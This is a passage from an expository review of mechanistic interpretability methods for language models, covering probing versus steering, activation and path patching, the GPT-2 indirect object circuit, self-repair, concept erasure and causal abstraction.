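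In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, although a direction between the two steered better than either. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore affect behaviour without being the best one for changing it.

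In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe's direction into smaller parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the text. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

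They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and by how much a slight change in its strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers (with 54 features removed), compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. With 16 features in each group, the figures were about 12%, 6% and 1%.

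Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. The first ranking failed mostly because it ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The results therefore show only that, in one layer of one model, the geometry of the probe's weights did not identify which features affected behaviour.

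Steering may also fail to fix a problem that a probe can detect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from the model's other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only five points better than always guessing the more common kind. Another probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

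Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions. One targeted version lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and steering along a direction common to all the kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 points. A test on refusals confirmed that the steering code worked.

The probe may have detected a consequence of the faulty reasoning, since it used activations from the end of the finished response. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored only 54%, where chance was 50%. If the signal is only a result of the faulty reasoning, changing it would not correct that reasoning. Liu favours a different explanation, that the direction overlaps with others the model needs to answer correctly, so steering also disrupts useful computation. In reruns, steering changed 38–56% of the answers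 but did not improve accuracy.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a model that does use what a probe finds. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

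Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction for one square changed. If the model's move predictions depend on this information, they should be legal on the altered board, even where they would be illegal on the real one.

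To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of top predictions from the model, and added up the wrong and missing moves. After the edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the model could not have memorised what to do from its training games. For those boards, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

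Linear probes had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels caused the failure. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the same black disc switches category every turn. With labels that matched these categories, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case. A probe may therefore fail even when the model represents the information, because the researcher's labels don't match the form in which the model represents it.

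The earlier linear probes' accuracy of about 75% was also misleading, because it looked like evidence of a partial representation of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, was more accurate than this kind of probe.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that separates English from Chinese text. Pushing the model's activations along this direction at one layer made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size.

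Successful steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but several directions may have the same effect. *MetaOthello* (2026) tested models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. A probe for one version could alter the model's internal board in another version almost as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary language models, and argues that a vector's effect on behaviour does not show that it represents a particular concept.

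### What does a failed steering attempt prove?

If researchers steer along a probe's direction and the model's output doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a case where a working direction was known to exist, because earlier research had shown that Llama 2 7B encodes people's birth years along directions that affect its answers. They took the activations for two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along a direction with the second person's. They then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's real one. They compared directions from two probes with one trained specifically to make this intervention work. Lower numbers are better in both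 columns.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 13.7 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on intervention results | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe read the birth year best but had no effect as an intervention. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, made the probe less accurate and much more useful for steering. The reason is clear from the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal component, one of the independent directions along which the activations vary:

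weight = c / (v + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the birth year, v is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of regularisation. If λ is 0, a direction along which activations hardly vary can get a huge weight even if c is tiny and due to chance. A positive λ keeps the denominator from getting so small.

Emneby and colleagues measured reading errors on the examples they used to train the probes, so overfitting may make the ordinary probe look more accurate than it is. But they found the same pattern in a toy transformer, where they avoided sampling error by using every possible input up to a certain length. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary probe might have concluded that these models did not use the information.

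Steering also depends on the layer and the strength. In Srivastav's experiments, steering from English to Chinese worked well in layers 17–23 of the small Qwen model but poorly in the early layers and around layer 12. Strong steering at the last layer often produced repetitive text. The prompt may also matter. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this as a sign that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt.

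A failed attempt is therefore more informative if the researchers have tried several directions, layers and strengths, and shown that the same code can steer something else. Liu did all of this in the medical study, so the failure there is fairly good evidence against using fixed linear steering to correct those errors. But a small network that Liu trained to edit the activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, so the failure is not evidence against every intervention.

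### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. If a feature is most active on apologies, they might call it an "apology" feature. The label is a correlational claim about when the feature is active, and it may be wrong about what the feature does.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found features in two small models that were most active on disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI. Steering with these features instead gave the Qwen model a contemplative tone and made the Gemma model write as "we". The original label described where the features were active but not these effects.

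Even a perfect match between a feature and a concept can leave unclear which way to steer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers knew the true features and matched learned ones to them. The matching ignored sign, because a direction and its opposite correlate equally strongly with a concept. The first version of the steering code assumed that every match was positive, so it would have pushed any feature with a negative match the wrong way.

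Even when steering with a feature supports its label, the label may not hold in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can contribute consistently to a model's output without always favouring the same words. A researcher who steers with a feature on one kind of prompt has therefore tested its label only for prompts of that kind.

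## How are interventions carried out, and what does each kind show?

Besides steering a model, researchers can remove a component's contribution or replace an activation with one from another prompt. Some of these experiments test whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Others test whether changing a component is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference with the scores it computes before the softmax, which are called logits:

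logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A logit difference of d means that the model assigns "Mary" e^d times the probability it assigns "John". The original sentence is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt might replace "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | What the result bears on |
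|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output becomes zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated prompt | The prompt and all earlier computation | Necessity |
| Patching from corrupted to clean | A component's output takes its value from the corrupted prompt | The clean prompt and all earlier computation | Necessity |
| Patching from clean to corrupted | A component's output takes its value from the clean prompt | The corrupted prompt and all earlier computation | Sufficiency |
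| Path patching | What one component passes to another | What the first component passes to all the others | Necessity or sufficiency of that connection, depending on the direction |
| Steering | An activation gains an added vector | The prompt and all earlier computation | Sufficiency |

In every case, the layers after the change run as usual, and the researcher measures how the output differs from a run without the change.

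### Ablation

The simplest way to ablate an attention head is to set its output to zero, but this may disrupt later components that depend on the head's average output. Suppose one number in a head's output is 10 when the repeated name is John and 12 when it is Mary. Setting it to zero changes it by at least 10, although only the difference of 2 carries information about the name. Mean ablation would set the number to 11, which removes that information but keeps the average.

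The average preserves whatever the averaged prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to remove the information that a name had appeared twice. Every prompt in their task repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have kept that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names.

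Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The model produces this value for some input, but the results can vary a lot between draws, so researchers average over many.

A researcher can also ablate every component outside a proposed circuit. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient for it, given the values used to replace the other components.

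### Activation patching

Patching gives the researcher more control over what information changes. Patching between two ordinary prompts is also called an interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that establish that the answer is a country, since this is true of both prompts.

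To test sufficiency, the researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, runs the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result as follows, where each term is a logit difference:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

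Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 3/4, so the patch restored three quarters of the logit difference lost to the corruption. If several components pass the same information along a chain, each might score 3/4, so the score is not a component's share of the mechanism.

The researcher can also patch the corrupted activation into the clean run. If the effects of components added up, this would lower the logit difference from 3 to 0. If it falls only to 2.8, the activation was nearly sufficient to restore the behaviour but hardly necessary for it, which suggests that another component carries the same information.

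Heimersheim and Nanda describe two extreme cases. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If a signal from either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting one doesn't break it. Someone who patches in only one direction may therefore miss both components.

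Sufficiency in this sense is also easy to overinterpret, because a late activation may restore the answer just because it contains the results of earlier steps. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, even though the answer in the clean run also depends on the head and both words.

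The choice of measure can mislead too. A patch that damages the model may raise the logit difference by making the wrong answer less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately. Probabilities are harder to compare because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

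Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause acts. A drug might affect a disease directly, for example, and also give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which affects the disease in turn. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models. They measured bias as a ratio:

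y = P("he") / P("she")

After "The nurse said that", the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. After "The man said that", it was 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. If z is the activation of some neuron or head, the effects of changing "nurse" to "man" are:

Total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

Direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

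The total effect here is about 93. To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt but patch one component with the value it would have for "man". If that patch raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42, the indirect effect through the component would be 2. The direct effect covers every route that bypasses the component. Researchers average all three effects over many prompts.

In a nonlinear model, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, but Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they roughly did. In a related test with pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

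Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect more broadly, as the difference in any output measure m when z takes a different value:

Indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z₁ is the component's natural value, and z₂ can be its value on another prompt, an average value, or zero. By this definition, ablation and patching both measure indirect effects.

### Path patching

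An ordinary patch can affect everything downstream. If patching head A changes both the output and a later head, B, then A might influence the output through B, or it might do so directly while B strengthens or weakens the result.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish cases like these. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing A's output with its output from the second prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs, and records what B would compute from this input. In a final run on the first prompt, the researcher sets B's output to the recorded value, leaves A's output unchanged, and lets everything after B run as usual. Any change in the model's output must then have come from what A passed to B. In their version, this information can travel through MLPs but not through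 other heads.

The receiver can also be the final logits, in which case path patching measures a head's direct effect on the output. Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" differently, to mean the part of a word's influence that bypasses a chosen component.

### Steering

Steering with a vector v at strength α changes an activation h to:

h′ = h + αv

If the model then shows the behaviour, steering by that amount was sufficient to cause it. This does not show that the model relies on v when it behaves that way without steering. To test whether v is necessary, a researcher can remove the part of the activation h that lies along v. If v has length 1, this means replacing h with h − (h · v)v.

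A result at a single strength is hard to interpret, because a large enough intervention can disrupt almost anything. A dose-response curve, which plots the behaviour and the quality of the text at many strengths, is more informative. If v controls the behaviour, the effect should usually grow with α before the text deteriorates.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested several methods of editing activations on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts such as a request for a joke. Because the same α can change the activation by very different amounts depending on the method, they compared results by the size of that change. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the desired topic in the prompt worked better.

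Steering may need large strengths partly because later layers counteract it, as Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

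### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these methods to look for the whole circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits, with sentences about three unrelated people as the source, and found three heads that contributed strongly to the right answer, which they called name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name ("Mary" in the example). The heads also seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending only to a given name,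 that name was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching to their queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, identified four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition. The proposed algorithm is therefore to find the name that occurs twice, suppress it and copy the other one.

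The full circuit has 26 heads. With all the other heads mean-ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

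The circuit did worse on a test of completeness, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should still perform similarly. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original value. The full model must therefore have ways to do the task that the circuit lacks.

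### Later tests of the circuit

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the same path-patching procedure to a larger version of GPT-2 and found the same kinds of heads. Simpler methods find less of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. They also found different heads depending on whether they corrupted the prompt by swapping a name or by adding random noise to the name's embedding.

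The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers must make, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so a head in the circuit could still send information through connections outside it.

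In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation but 0.644 with resampling, on a scale where the full model scores 1. They also compared which of the two names the circuit and the model chose on each prompt. With mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its mistakes. The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always chose the right name would match 100% of the right answers and none of the mistakes.

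Adding 63 omitted components to the circuit, each a head at a particular token position, raised the share of the model's mistakes that it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate set of prompts. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains fairly well how GPT-2 small gets the task right, but it omits much of what causes the model's mistakes.

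A faithfulness score can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues tested one automatically discovered circuit that scored 1.486 with mean ablation but reproduced only 11.4% of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

The circuit's size also depends on how much faithfulness is required. For one model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit for this task needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%.

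### Redundancy

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either one can do the same job alone. The intact model's logit difference is 3.

| Components removed | If either A or B is enough | If the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant case, separate ablations suggest that neither component matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. In the other case, the separate effects add up to 6, twice the effect of removing both. The remedy is to ablate the components jointly and calculate:

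interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

This is 3 in the redundant case, −3 when the model needs both, and 0 when the two contribute independently.

Wang and colleagues discovered redundancy by ablating all three name movers at once, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then identified eight backup heads that had taken over some of the name movers' function. A researcher who looked only at the intact model could have missed these heads.

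Redundancy varies in strength. In the gender-bias study, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. But researchers can't rule out redundancy by testing every combination of heads, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They have to rely on samples, groups of similar heads and searches for the worst case.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player was known for, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating that layer.

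Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they now lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed an ablation.

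Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

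If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this has nothing to do with backup components. Before the model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive:

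change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, although no other head or MLP has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but say this is only a rough guide. They recommend either holding the scaling factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the vector's length a lot.

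Ablation can also appear to trigger repair when a later component was already offsetting the ablated one in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This correctly measures the head's net contribution, and seems too small only when compared with its direct effect of 1.

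Self-repair is therefore a bigger problem for measuring how much a component matters than for finding the most important ones. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. Those effects are still large enough to detect after partial compensation, but components near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

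### Averages that hide opposite effects

If an intervention raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero. An average can also make an effect look general when only one kind of prompt produces it.

The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature was involved in indirect object identification only when the sentence began with the name that would be repeated, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but it seemed important for the task when researchers averaged over all the prompts. In the second, a steering vector smoothly increased a model's average tendency to express support for gun rights, but it had the opposite effect on a substantial fraction of prompts.

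Whole circuits can have the same problem. In one set of results from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of 0.87 on those prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. A circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.94 on those and 0.93 on ABBA prompts. If the researchers had tested the first circuit only on ABBA prompts, it would have looked adequate.

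The obvious remedy is to report the effect on each prompt, or at least the spread of effects and the results for subgroups chosen in advance. The forum post warns against searching for subgroups afterwards, because if enough divisions of the data are tried, one will by chance seem to explain the variation.

### Incomplete and damaging erasure

Researchers often want to remove a concept rather than a component. If the edit leaves some of the concept behind, the behaviour may survive because the model still uses what is left. The edit can also damage other information, and that damage may be the cause of any change in behaviour.

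Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". An ideal edit would change whether the model represents the subject as singular or plural without changing how it represents the nearer noun. To check whether the edits did this, they trained separate validation probes for the two properties on data not used to design the edits.

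For an edit that is supposed to change singular to plural, the measures are:

completeness = 1 − d(probe's prediction after the edit, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − d(prediction for the other property after the edit, prediction before) / m

The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest distance possible in that case. If the probe gives an 80% probability that the subject is plural after the edit, completeness is 0.8. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 90% to 60%, d is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which they call reliability and which is about 0.73 in this example. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is low because its completeness is low.

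A comparison of six methods for editing a property in BERT's internal states showed a trade-off between completeness (how fully the edit changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that tried to erase the property were much less reliable than those that changed it to the opposite value. The more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, so a weak effect may be due to a poor edit rather than an unimportant property.

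These results come from one small model and two simple properties, and the validation probes, like other probes, show only what is decodable. Even so, researchers should show that a concept is gone before reporting that erasing it had no effect.

### Matched random controls

An intervention may change behaviour simply because it disturbs the model, which is why Elazar and colleagues also removed random directions from BERT.

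*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applied such a control to indirect object identification in six models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. The researchers looked for a small set of directions that carried the answer. Removing those directions lowered the AUROC for telling the two possible answers apart to 0.52–0.55, close to chance, while removing random directions left it at 1. Removing a concept vector (the difference between average activations) left it at 0.94–1. A researcher who had ablated only that vector might have concluded that the models did not need the information.

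Comparing a circuit with random components is not always a strict enough test. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside a circuit with values from prompts on which GPT-2 small had made mistakes. The circuit then reproduced more of the model's mistakes, but adding a constant to the repeated name's logit reproduced at least as many, so the increase alone does not show that the new values restored part of the mechanism. The 63 components they added to the original circuit passed a stricter test, reproducing more mistakes than either a matched set of random components or a constant shift towards the wrong name.

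## When does an intervention support a claim about mechanism?

Patching can show that a component affects a model's output. A claim about mechanism also covers what the component computes and how later components use the result. Suppose a researcher swaps one attention head's output and the model's answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The head might pass on a name, a position in the sentence, or a signal that one name occurred twice, and changing any of these could have changed the answer.

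To tell such possibilities apart, researchers can write the proposed mechanism as an algorithm and match its variables to parts of the network. They then predict what each swap should do if the network follows the algorithm, and compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions hold for every intervention in an agreed set, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

### Adding three numbers

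A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a part of its hidden layer called L3, and then adds the third number.

To test this, a researcher runs the network on [4, 5, 6] and saves the value of L3, which should stand for 9. The researcher then runs the network on [1, 3, 5], for which the normal answer is also 9, but replaces L3 with the saved value. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now add 9 and 5 and output 14. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result of each swap. Other hypotheses about L3 make other predictions:

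| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first two numbers, stored separately | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |

An output of 14 rules out the first four hypotheses but not the last. To rule out the last too, the researcher would have to look for a smaller part of L3 that carries only the first number. Swapping that part alone would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

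Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The most informative swaps are those for which the algorithm predicts a change in output. If the saved value had come from [2, 2, 6], the partial sum would have been 4 in both runs, so even a component that the network never uses would have passed the test. The Stanford post reports that some models do a task perfectly but have imperfect interchange accuracy, so they must solve it in some way other than the proposed one.

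Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The map τ translates the state of the network L into values of the variables in the algorithm H. Each intervention i on the network has a matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. Running L under i and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as running H under ω(i). In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons, and no two groups overlap.

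Real networks rarely meet the condition exactly. If a network matches an algorithm on 95% of swaps, a researcher could always write a second algorithm with an exception for every mismatch. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more. For example, it lets us say that the network gave the wrong answer because it represented two different shapes as the same.

### Learning which part to swap

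Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can fail even if the network uses the variable. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, where a is the variable of interest. Swapping either neuron alone changes both a and b. But half the sum of the two neurons is a and half their difference is b, so a researcher who rotates the axes by 45 degrees can swap a alone. If a = 1 and b = 2 in the first run, the neurons hold 3 and −1. If a = 5 in the second run, swapping only a into the first run sets the neurons to 7 and 3.

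Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable should occupy. For each pair of inputs, the method then changes the layer's activation to:

h′ = Rᵀ[M R h_source + (I − M) R h_base]

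R is the rotation, and M keeps the first k numbers and sets the rest to zero. The method rotates both activations, takes the first k numbers from the source run and the rest from the base run, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs.

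In one test case, a network is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs show the same relation (both matching, or both differing). The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual neurons fitted this algorithm, but that it did fit after they rotated the network's activation space.

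In the 2023 paper, the researchers also tried to split the subspace for equality into parts that represented the individual objects. They could not, which suggests that the network had computed whether the objects were equal. In a second task, about whether one word's meaning entails another's, a subspace had also passed the test perfectly, but the researchers could split it into parts that carried the identities of the words. The perfect score had not revealed this ambiguity, which the last two rows of the table above describe.

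Choosing k, the number of dimensions to swap, by hand is slow for large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, replaced manual choice with a learned mask that sets k.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The hypothesis being tested specifies which differences between inputs should not matter to each component. Researchers replace the components' activations with values from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and check how much of the model's performance remains.

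In the addition example, we could run the network on [1, 3, 5] but replace L3's value with its value from a run on [2, 2, 8], because the first two numbers add up to 4 in both. We could also replace the value of any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value from a run on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 9.

A vague hypothesis passes this test easily. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no real replacements, so it cannot fail. A good score is therefore better evidence when the hypothesis permits many replacements. Even then, the test could not show whether L3 holds a sum or two separate numbers, since 2 + 2 + 5 is also 9.

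### How many explanations pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. The two algorithms always produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

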